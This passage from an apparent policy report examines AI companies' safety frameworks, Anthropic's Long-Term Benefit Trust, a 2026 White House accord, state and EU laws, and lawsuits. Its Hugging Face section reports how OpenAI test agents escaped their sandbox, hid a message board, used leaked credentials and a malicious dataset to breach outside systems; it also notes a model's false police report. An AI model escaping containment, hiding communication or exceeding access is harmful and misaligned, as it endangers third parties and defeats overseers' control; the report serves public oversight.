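All three companies can change their frameworks without anyone else's consent. Google replaced its principles and published the new ones on the same day. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using the clause about rivals, but the clause's four conditions include no waiting period and no outside judge of whether OpenAI has met them.

Anthropic's procedure is more elaborate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it need not give advance notice.

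Anthropic makes changes to its safety framework easy to follow. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions, five of which took effect between February and July 2026, and links to marked-up copies of recent revisions. After some readers pointed out that version 3.0 was unclear about what AI had to double, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because progress depends on computing power as well as productivity.

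Small edits to a safety framework can matter close to a release. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It applied that standard to a new model for the first time the same month. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have been right, but the change meant it did not have to meet the stricter version. A fixed delay between publishing a change and applying it would let employees and outside experts object before the company relied on the new wording.

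### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this form allows directors to pursue the public purpose, and that the trust gives people the power to choose directors who will do so. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither an election nor a fall in the share price can remove them.

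Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, sets out how it divides control.

| Holder | Power |
|---|---|
| The trust (Class T shares) | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on other matters put to stockholders |
| The seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
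| Employees other than the founders (Class E shares) | Vote on certain limited matters |
| Public investors (Class A shares) | One vote per share, which the founders can outvote |
| Mainly business partners (Class N shares) | Generally no vote |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but its majority depends on one seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, explains that one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust is therefore sure of only three seats, the same number the founders control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

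Employees' political donations suggest they might use that vote to protect safety. But many also own shares, whose value could fall if the company held back a profitable model.

The trust also lacked a majority in practice, although it had the right to one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four seats was empty, so the trust's directors were three of the six on the board. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

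Outsiders have long doubted how independent the trustees are. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the agreement behind the trust could leave it weak even if nobody intended it. The agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops, who assumed it contained some way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the trust's power has no end date but that the company can amend it. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, so the trust could become more powerful over time.

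If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, both its board and the trust must approve the Risk Report containing this argument. OpenAI's four conditions include no such check. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

However, these powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can rewrite after only consulting the trustees. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, if they were willing to risk a public fight with the founders. The trust was already in place when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the withdrawal. The trustees, whose duty is to the long-term benefit of humanity, may have agreed with Anthropic that pausing alone would not serve it.

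Anthropic can also face financial pressure that doesn't come through shareholder votes, which the trust was meant to counter. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Suppliers have also become shareholders. Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock in November, and Google bought about $10 billion. The trustees can choose directors who are willing to delay a model for a year, but the company would still have to pay for the computing.

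## The September 2026 safety accord with the Trump administration

A company can rewrite its own safety framework without asking anyone. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a promise that would be harder to change quietly, because they made it together and President Trump also signed it. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. That name matches an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

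### What the companies agreed to do

The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
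- an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the wording about hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

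This structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines the results, and a board committee hears from all of them. But financial auditors measure a company against accounting rules that others wrote. Under the accord, the company decides what its controls are meant to do and the auditor assesses whether they work "as intended", so a company with undemanding controls could pass its audit.

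The accord also does not set a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, although all six companies had accepted such a limit in the Seoul commitments.

### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day.

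Most early reports list Musk's company as xAI, while those from December list SpaceX. Both names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) uses a combined name, SpaceXAI. The board committee that the accord requires would presumably be part of SpaceX's board, which also oversees rockets and satellites.

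Five of the six signatories had made the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration, and xAI was new. The other ten companies from 2023 did not sign in 2026, and neither did Apple, which had joined the commitments in 2024. Two of the ten, Microsoft and Amazon, develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers. Two weeks after the signing, Microsoft's president called for "real and effective" standards and set out his own proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

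### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The News International pointed out in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it and assigns no agency to enforce it.

Trump defended this approach to reporters after the signing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused them. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

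A few days after the accord, the government gained a way to follow up on it. Trump had said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027.

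*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the warning carried no specific penalty.

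A company that breaks a morally binding promise risks its reputation (R in the earlier formula) and whatever officials choose to do to it. Officials can do a great deal without a new law, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions on military use. But no rule obliges officials to punish a broken promise, so a company on good terms with them can hope to escape punishment. Political donations and contacts protect a company better against discretionary penalties than against those a court can impose.

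### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Staff and outside experts probe new models before release | Companies monitor models during training and deployment; outsiders assess the controls |
| Information sharing | Companies work towards sharing information on dangers with governments and each other | Companies meet regularly to set standards |
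| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Not mentioned |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | Not mentioned |
| AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or other labels | Not mentioned |
| Public reports | Publish capabilities, limitations and test results | Reports go to a board committee |
| Bias, privacy and children | Prioritise research and protection | Not mentioned |
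| Public benefit | Develop AI for problems such as cancer | General hope of "a positive future" |
| Models that enter other systems | Test for self-replication | Controls to prevent it |
| Internal team, auditor and board committee | Not mentioned | Required |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No end date, whether or not the law requires the same steps |

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the main subject the two documents share. The 2026 accord dropped bias and discrimination, probably because of the change of party, since Biden's officials had emphasised them and Trump's had not. The change of party is a poor explanation for the loss of weight security, because Republicans who worry about China have good reason to want American companies to protect their models from theft. Some subjects may have disappeared because six rivals had to agree on one page. Zuckerberg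 called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

The Trump administration put part of the government's side of information sharing in a separate executive order from June 2026. Under the order, companies can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that this access is also voluntary and that the government cannot use it to block a release. Michael's reporting system would add warnings about incidents.

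The accord's new provisions are about who checks a company's work. In 2023 the Associated Press criticised the earlier commitments for not specifying who would audit the technology. The accord improves on them by specifying an auditor, although the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor could examine practices that Wang and colleagues could not score in 2024 because companies had published nothing about them.

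On the other hand, the public may learn less under the accord than under the 2023 commitments. The researchers could score those commitments only because companies published documents about their models, as one of the commitments required. The accord requires each company to report to its own directors, who may keep the reports private.

The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them. In the 2026 accord, they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but that they would take the steps regardless. Under that wording, a new law would not be a reason to stop.

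### A practice that both parties use

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first days back in office. Twenty months later, he was seeking the same kind of voluntary pledge that Biden had obtained from the same companies. Such pledges are useful to a president of either party because they need no vote in Congress, take effect at once, and let him appear alongside the heads of famous companies. The White House website also lists a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" and a "Pledge to America's Youth" among Trump's initiatives.

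The Trump administration, however, used its accord in place of rules, whereas the Biden administration had used its pledges to prepare for them. Biden's officials called their pledges a bridge to government action and followed them with an executive order within months. At the signing in 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

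Presidents and companies may keep making pledges because doing so requires little of either side, so the survival of the practice is weak evidence that pledges bind anyone. New pledges can even weaken older ones. Nobody withdrew the 2023 commitments when the companies signed the accord, so the promises on watermarks, bias and weight security are still formally in place. But Trump's task force follows up only on the accord, and no official is assigned to ask about the earlier promises. A company could therefore let one lapse without announcing that it had broken it.

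The same could happen to the accord. A future president could dissolve the task force that reminds companies of their promises, but could not cancel the promises themselves by executive order, just as Trump could not cancel those made in 2023.

### Supporters and critics

The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasted Amodei, who stressed that it was only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as settled and said that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start. Its sentence about future laws helps explain how people with such different aims could support it, because the wording lets Amodei expect legislation without committing Sacks to any.

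Some supporters of self-regulation also had reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) said the accord was "in many ways a positive step" and charted a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Professional auditors objected more specifically that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one was examined thoroughly and the other superficially. An evaluator might agree to exclude major risks from its work, or might assess controls it had helped to design, and a customer who saw only the favourable report would not know.

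Desai proposed that assessors disclose their business relationships with a developer before they begin, use defined criteria, and have their own work independently reviewed. She also argued that the job requires two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while assurance firms know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

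Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that require qualified assessors. The same caution applies to *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor. It argued that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that pays for its own audit and can choose any auditor has an incentive to pick a cheap and lenient one. Anthropic's safety framework already requires the outsiders who review certain risk reports to be financially independent.

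Advocates of binding law thought better auditing would not be enough. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm, Duball reported. His argument concerns incentives, since developers make the decisions but the public bears much of the loss when those decisions go wrong. An audit does not shift that loss back to the developer.

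Congress was not close to passing such a law in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The accord's defenders could reasonably answer Pascal that the realistic alternative at the time was no agreement. That answer would fail if the accord made a law less likely by giving Congress a reason to wait. So far the accord has not stopped the signatories from asking for more. OpenAI announced its campaign for mandatory "speed limits" a month after signing.

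### The deadlines agreed on 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the task force's leaders and agreed on a schedule, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) set out its terms, which are shown here with what people outside the companies will be able to verify.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders can check |
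|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one, but not how much power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap is public, and how specific it is |
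| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the company reports a meeting, but probably not what directors concluded |

The companies also promised roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that by the same date they must publish a process for controls that keep models from unexpectedly entering digital or technical systems.

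Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make some failures easier to see, because nobody could have said when an undated promise was overdue. If a company has named no auditor and published no roadmap by 1 January, journalists can ask why.

The schedule has gaps, though, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments, and there is still no clear penalty for missing one. The companies have not defined the "critical areas" that their controls should cover. They have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. A board committee could therefore review compliance in January before any auditor had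 reported to it.

Responsibility for checking the companies is divided among several parties, each with a limited role. Anyone can read a published roadmap. The auditor can test only the controls its contract covers. The board committee sees the most, but its members are directors of the company under review. The task force can ask for evidence, but the schedule, as reported, does not oblige it to publish its findings. It will communicate with the companies through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, rather than with each one separately. That may be efficient, but it could make one company's failure harder to notice.

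From 3 January 2027, Democratic committee chairs in Congress will be able to demand documents and call executives to testify. They had no part in the accord and have less reason than the task force to present it as a success. Their questions could reveal more about compliance than the accord requires companies to disclose, particularly if they ask for auditors' contracts and board reports.

### Five weeks before the midterms

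Trump and the companies signed the accord five weeks before the 3 November election. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described opposition to data centres as a political problem for Republicans. It cited a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. A public safety promise could reassure these voters without slowing AI development.

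Factors other than the election could also explain the date. AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems over the summer, and some industry leaders were urging developers to slow down, so any administration would have faced pressure to respond that autumn. The companies also had commercial reasons to reassure people, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

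Signing the accord fit easily into a hedging strategy, although it was not a hedge by itself because it pleased the party already in power. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for binding rules before they signed, and the accord did not require them to withdraw those requests. They could tell the White House that they supported its approach and tell Democrats that they also wanted a law.

The events after the vote are more informative than the date of the signing. A month after Republicans lost both chambers, the administration called the companies back and agreed on deadlines with them. It could have let the accord fade instead, so this counts against the most cynical reading, that the accord was useful only for the campaign. But by December both sides had a new political reason to show progress. A Democratic Congress was about to take office, and companies with auditors and safety standards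 in place could argue more convincingly that it didn't need to pass a law.

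## Laws that make published safety pledges enforceable

Under the September accord, officials can choose whether to punish a company that breaks its pledges. California has had a firmer arrangement since 1 January 2026, when the state gained the power to fine a large AI developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. Older laws against misleading customers and investors also apply to safety claims. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and the lawsuits that followed are early tests of these laws.

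### How SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law.

The act covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A laboratory with lower revenue would therefore be exempt from those duties, even if its model were very powerful.

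The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must update the framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025) and publish a report on its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

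A large developer breaks the law if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework

The duty to follow the framework makes a pledge enforceable. California can hold a developer to the limits the developer set for itself, but it does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

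Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that employees may sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting problems.

These fines are small for the companies they apply to. If a developer earns $1 billion a month and delaying a model would cost it 2% of one month's revenue, the delay would cost $20 million, twenty times the maximum fine for one violation. In the earlier formula, SB 53 therefore adds little to L, the cost of punishment. It probably does more by raising q, the chance of punishment, and R, the loss of reputation, because a company would not want a court to find that it ignored its own safety rules.

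Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed the duty to publish risk assessments of models that developers use internally, a category that includes the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state receives summaries of these assessments but must keep them confidential.

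### How a company can lawfully weaken its framework

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore delete the promise first, as long as the new framework still covers the required subjects.

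This procedure is still stricter than the one for a voluntary pledge. The company cannot make the change secretly, and it remains liable for anything it did while the old wording was in force. A misleading justification could break the rule against false statements. But the act does not require notice before a change takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has used it to release a model.

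The enforceable document may also be less ambitious than the company's best-known promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause, which may not have changed its legal obligations.

Vague wording makes breaches hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable of cyberattacks, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it called its own wording ambiguous. A company in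 this position can cite the ambiguity to defend its past conduct and then rewrite the passage in its own favour.

The law could encourage vagueness, because a developer that promises less has fewer ways to break its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks were vague before SB 53 took effect. Legislators could counter this by requiring every framework to include minimum safeguards.

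### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adopts most of California's structure. The bill legislators passed that June would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's changes removed this ban, so New York, like California, mainly enforces the safety commitments companies write for themselves. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, later faced a well-funded campaign against his run for Congress.

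The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable.

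| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | Generally, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
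| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |

For a company with $12 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $360 million, or 360 times California's maximum for one violation. European law also makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework, because a signatory's framework must still satisfy the code, and the AI Act applies even to a company that leaves the code.

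Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief at the time, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while no leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act and to show in some other way that it did.

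### Misleading the public

Every American state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal one. These laws can apply to a safety pledge even if the company made it voluntarily. If a company falsely claims that outside experts test every model, customers may have relied on that claim.

Under deception law, a promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. If managers meant the promise and later dropped it because a competitor had caught up, they may not have deceived anyone. Kydland and Prescott described this kind of failure, and deception law largely does not cover it. The law applies more easily to claims about what a company is doing now, such as how closely it monitors its tests.

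Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings about ChatGPT. Most of the suit concerns harm to users, especially children, but one of its ten counts alleges fraudulent misrepresentation about safety, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

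Florida also uses a specific voluntary pledge. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. TokenFeed's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Building Something That Works Too Well* reports an allegation that the company gave safety only 1% to 2%. A numerical pledge is much easier to test in court than a promise to take safety seriously. But Florida may still have to prove that OpenAI never meant to provide the computing power, or that it misled people about how much it provided.

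### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public takes on further liability for what it tells investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the offering's registration document without having to prove that the company lied on purpose. Anthropic accepted this risk when it went public in November 2026. The law protects many forecasts by established public companies from investors' lawsuits, but not those made in connection with a company's first public offering.

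A separate rule against securities fraud covers later statements, as well as sales of shares by private companies such as OpenAI. Investors who sue under it must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Courts have let shareholders sue over misleading claims about physical safety. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million. But in 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too general for investors to rely on. An AI company that tells investors it "prioritises safety" would probably have the same defence, but it would not have that defence if it falsely claimed to have completed a particular test.

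Securities law has an advantage over SB 53 when the government changes, because investors can sue without waiting for an official to act. A company therefore cannot avoid the risk of a lawsuit by befriending whoever is in power. However, securities law protects shareholders rather than the public. If a company secretly breaks a safety pledge and its profits rise, shareholders lose nothing until the breach becomes known and the share price falls.

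### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a detailed account of the attack, based on a legal complaint that drew heavily on reports by OpenAI and METR.

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks without the filters that block such behaviour in its products. The agents running on the model were meant to have no internet access, only an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They turned Artifactory into a hidden message board and by 26 May had found a way through it to the internet. On 26 June they took administrator control of it.

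OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. The agents then built a new message board. On 10 and 11 July they used leaked passwords to request access to private data on Hugging Face, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers reveal more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

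The restart matters most legally because, if OpenAI had seen signs of the earlier escape and resumed testing without fixing the cause, it would be harder to call the attack an unforeseeable accident.

### Three lawsuits

| Plaintiff and date | Defendants | Main laws | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, based on the state's computer crime law | A ban on unauthorised access to computers, including by AI agents; no damages |
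| Four advocacy groups, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | A court order; no damages |
| State of California, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | A court order, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |

LASST, a legal nonprofit, argues that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused others to do so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's central claim is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The group also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, even though the agents chose the target.

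LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

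In November, four advocacy groups (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) filed the broadest suit, which names most of the industry. It seeks an injunction rather than money for victims, and it is not a class action. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several companies were investigating many other cases in which models acted without human control. One example is a false report to the Philadelphia police, which officials attributed to an Anthropic model. All five companies had signed Trump's accord weeks before the suit.

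California's own suit relies most directly on safety promises. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies. The state also brings a public nuisance claim, which treats the testing itself as a danger to anyone with an internet-connected computer and does not depend on anything OpenAI said.

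OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other places the agents reached, including the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and OpenAI's own store of passwords. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

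The front page of California's complaint does not cite SB 53. One possible reason is that the act counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and neither has been reported from the attack on Hugging Face. The state might still succeed with a claim that OpenAI failed to follow its published framework, but it would have to identify a sufficiently clear promise. The older law is broader, and its small fines can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, at $1,250 per violation.

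Bonta may have another way to enforce OpenAI's promises. In 2025 he allowed OpenAI to restructure after it signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Unlike a voluntary pledge, a binding agreement gives the state the right to go to court. Schelling considered that right very useful for making promises believable.

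All three cases are at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI or any other company broke the law. Still, officials of both parties are putting pressure on OpenAI. Florida's Uthmeier, a Republican, asked a court in September to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, also a Republican, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hedging between the parties in Washington gives a company little protection against state officials, who answer to different voters.

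### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could end much of this state regulation by overriding it. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans changed the proposal to make federal broadband money depend on compliance, and then negotiated over a five-year version. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Many Republicans had sided with their states, partly to protect laws on children's safety and artists' rights.

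Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, by adding it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. The order also called for a federal law to override conflicting state rules. The White House sent Congress recommendations for one in March 2026, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

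The companies took different positions on state laws, and some changed theirs.

| Company | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
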